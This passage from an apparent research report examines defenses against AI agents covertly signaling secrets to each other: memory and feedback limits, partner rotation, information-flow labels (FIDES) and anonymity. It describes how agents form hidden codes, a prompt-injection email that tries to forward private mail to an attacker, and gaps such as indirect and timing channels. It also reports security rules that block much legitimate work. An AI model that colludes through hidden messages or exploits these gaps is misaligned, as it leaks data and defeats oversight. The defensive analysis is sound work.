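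A memory limit also has to cover any notes that agents keep. Talebirad and colleagues told agents to develop a code from 64 possible messages. Agents with a private notebook reached 94 percent accuracy while seeing only the last ten rounds. Agents without a notebook scored between 34 and 52 percent, whether they could see 5 rounds or 40. Each of these results comes from a single run.

Withholding feedback can prevent a code from forming, as it did for Sonnet–Sol pairs in the sentence-selection game, but it may not erase a code that agents have already learned. Sol pairs that stopped getting feedback after eight rounds kept the partial code they had by then. Dineen and colleagues did not test this defense in the incident games.

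Agents with similar expectations may not need feedback. In another experiment, Sol pairs were openly allowed to signal 16 values by writing descriptions of the weather and time of day. One of the four pairs that got no feedback made no errors. The four pairs averaged 38 percent accuracy after 24 rounds, while pairs with feedback reached 100 percent.

These limits also remove information that agents need for legitimate work. An agent without memory may repeat questions or lose track of an investigation, and one without feedback cannot learn from its mistakes. Feedback can also be hard to hide. For example, if the customer blocks the right connection, both companies may see the attack stop.

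Changing partners often might prevent agents from learning each other's habits, but Dineen and colleagues did not test this directly. The closest evidence comes from an earlier study in which senders could openly signal through their wording. Giving the receiver a history from another game reduced accuracy to 19.6 percent, no better than guessing. A new partner would therefore probably have to learn the code from scratch, unless it received the old partner's records or shared the sender's expectations. Frequent changes would also deprive agents of legitimate experience with each other.

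### Keeping the secret and the message apart

Information-flow control tracks data with labels, so it does not depend on finding or changing suspicious wording. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels the data an agent uses. Confidentiality labels specify who may read the data, and integrity labels specify whether it comes from a trusted source. When an agent combines data, the result's labels are at least as strict as those of each input. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

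Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to forward private mail to an attacker. Once the agent has read this untrusted email, a fixed rule prevents it from sending mail to an outside address, even if it tries to follow the instruction. FIDES can also complete the original task without showing the emails to the main agent. A separate model, which cannot send mail or use other tools, writes the summary, and the main agent forwards it without reading it.

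The same approach could have stopped the leak in the incident games. If the finding were restricted to the security company, any update from an agent that had seen it would carry the same restriction, and the system would not deliver that update to the customer, regardless of its content. The company could instead assign the updates to an agent that had never seen the finding. An agent that only had to summarize a public report could do so without the finding, but one that also investigated the incident would need to see it.

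FIDES's formal guarantee covers direct flows, in which secret data or something derived from it ends up where an outsider can read it. It does not cover the timing of actions, the size of network messages, or indirect flows, in which a secret affects which actions an agent takes. Someone who sees the sequence of actions may therefore learn something about the secret. NorthCoast's bids in the spectrum auction conveyed a message in a similar way, through their timing and target.

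Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover indirect flows, but thought it too restrictive because it would essentially prevent an agent from taking any publicly visible action after using a tool that might have read secret data.

An operator can also let a small, known amount of information through. FIDES can label a result as a yes-or-no answer, and a rule can permit its release because it carries at most 1 bit. Many such answers together could still reveal a longer secret.

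Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows how many tasks agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Setting | Basic agent, no security rules | Basic agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
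| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across the four settings, completion averaged 84 percent for the basic agent without rules, 42 percent for the basic agent with rules, and 50 percent for FIDES. In separate tests with attacks, the rules blocked every prompt injection. The researchers did not test agents trying to leak a secret through their wording.

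The rules blocked some of the lost tasks by design. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, and once it had read the file, it could not make payments. In other cases, GPT-4o made mistakes with the placeholders that stood for hidden data. FIDES completed 41 percent of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 percent with OpenAI's more capable o1 model. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the rules would still block some legitimate work.

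Another way to protect an agent is to have it plan before it sees untrusted data. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that this is less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, in which agents must keep checking results and changing their approach.

### Would hiding agents' identities help?

The FCC made retaliation harder by hiding bidders' names during its 2008 auction. A platform could similarly hide agents' identities from each other while recording them in its own log. A receiver that could not tell its many senders apart would find it harder to learn any one sender's code. None of the experiments described here tested this defense against covert signaling.

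The comparison with auctions is limited because anonymous bidding worked partly by removing the threat of punishment. The agents in the incident games did not need to threaten each other, because both gained when the receiver learned the secret. With only two agents, hiding their names would have made no difference.

Agents that write freely could also recognize each other by style. Ordinary text leaves much more room for such a signature than the trailing digits of a bid did, although rewriting might remove some of the signature.

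Agents may not need to recognize each other to develop a shared code. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment, a whole population of randomly paired agents settled on one letter. The game rewarded agents for matching and involved no secret, but the result suggests that hiding identities could lead to one code shared by the whole group instead of many private ones.

Anonymity could also interfere with agents' legitimate work more than it interferes with bidding in an auction. A bidder can respond to a price without knowing who offered it, but an agent often needs to know who sent a request and whether the sender has the authority to make it.
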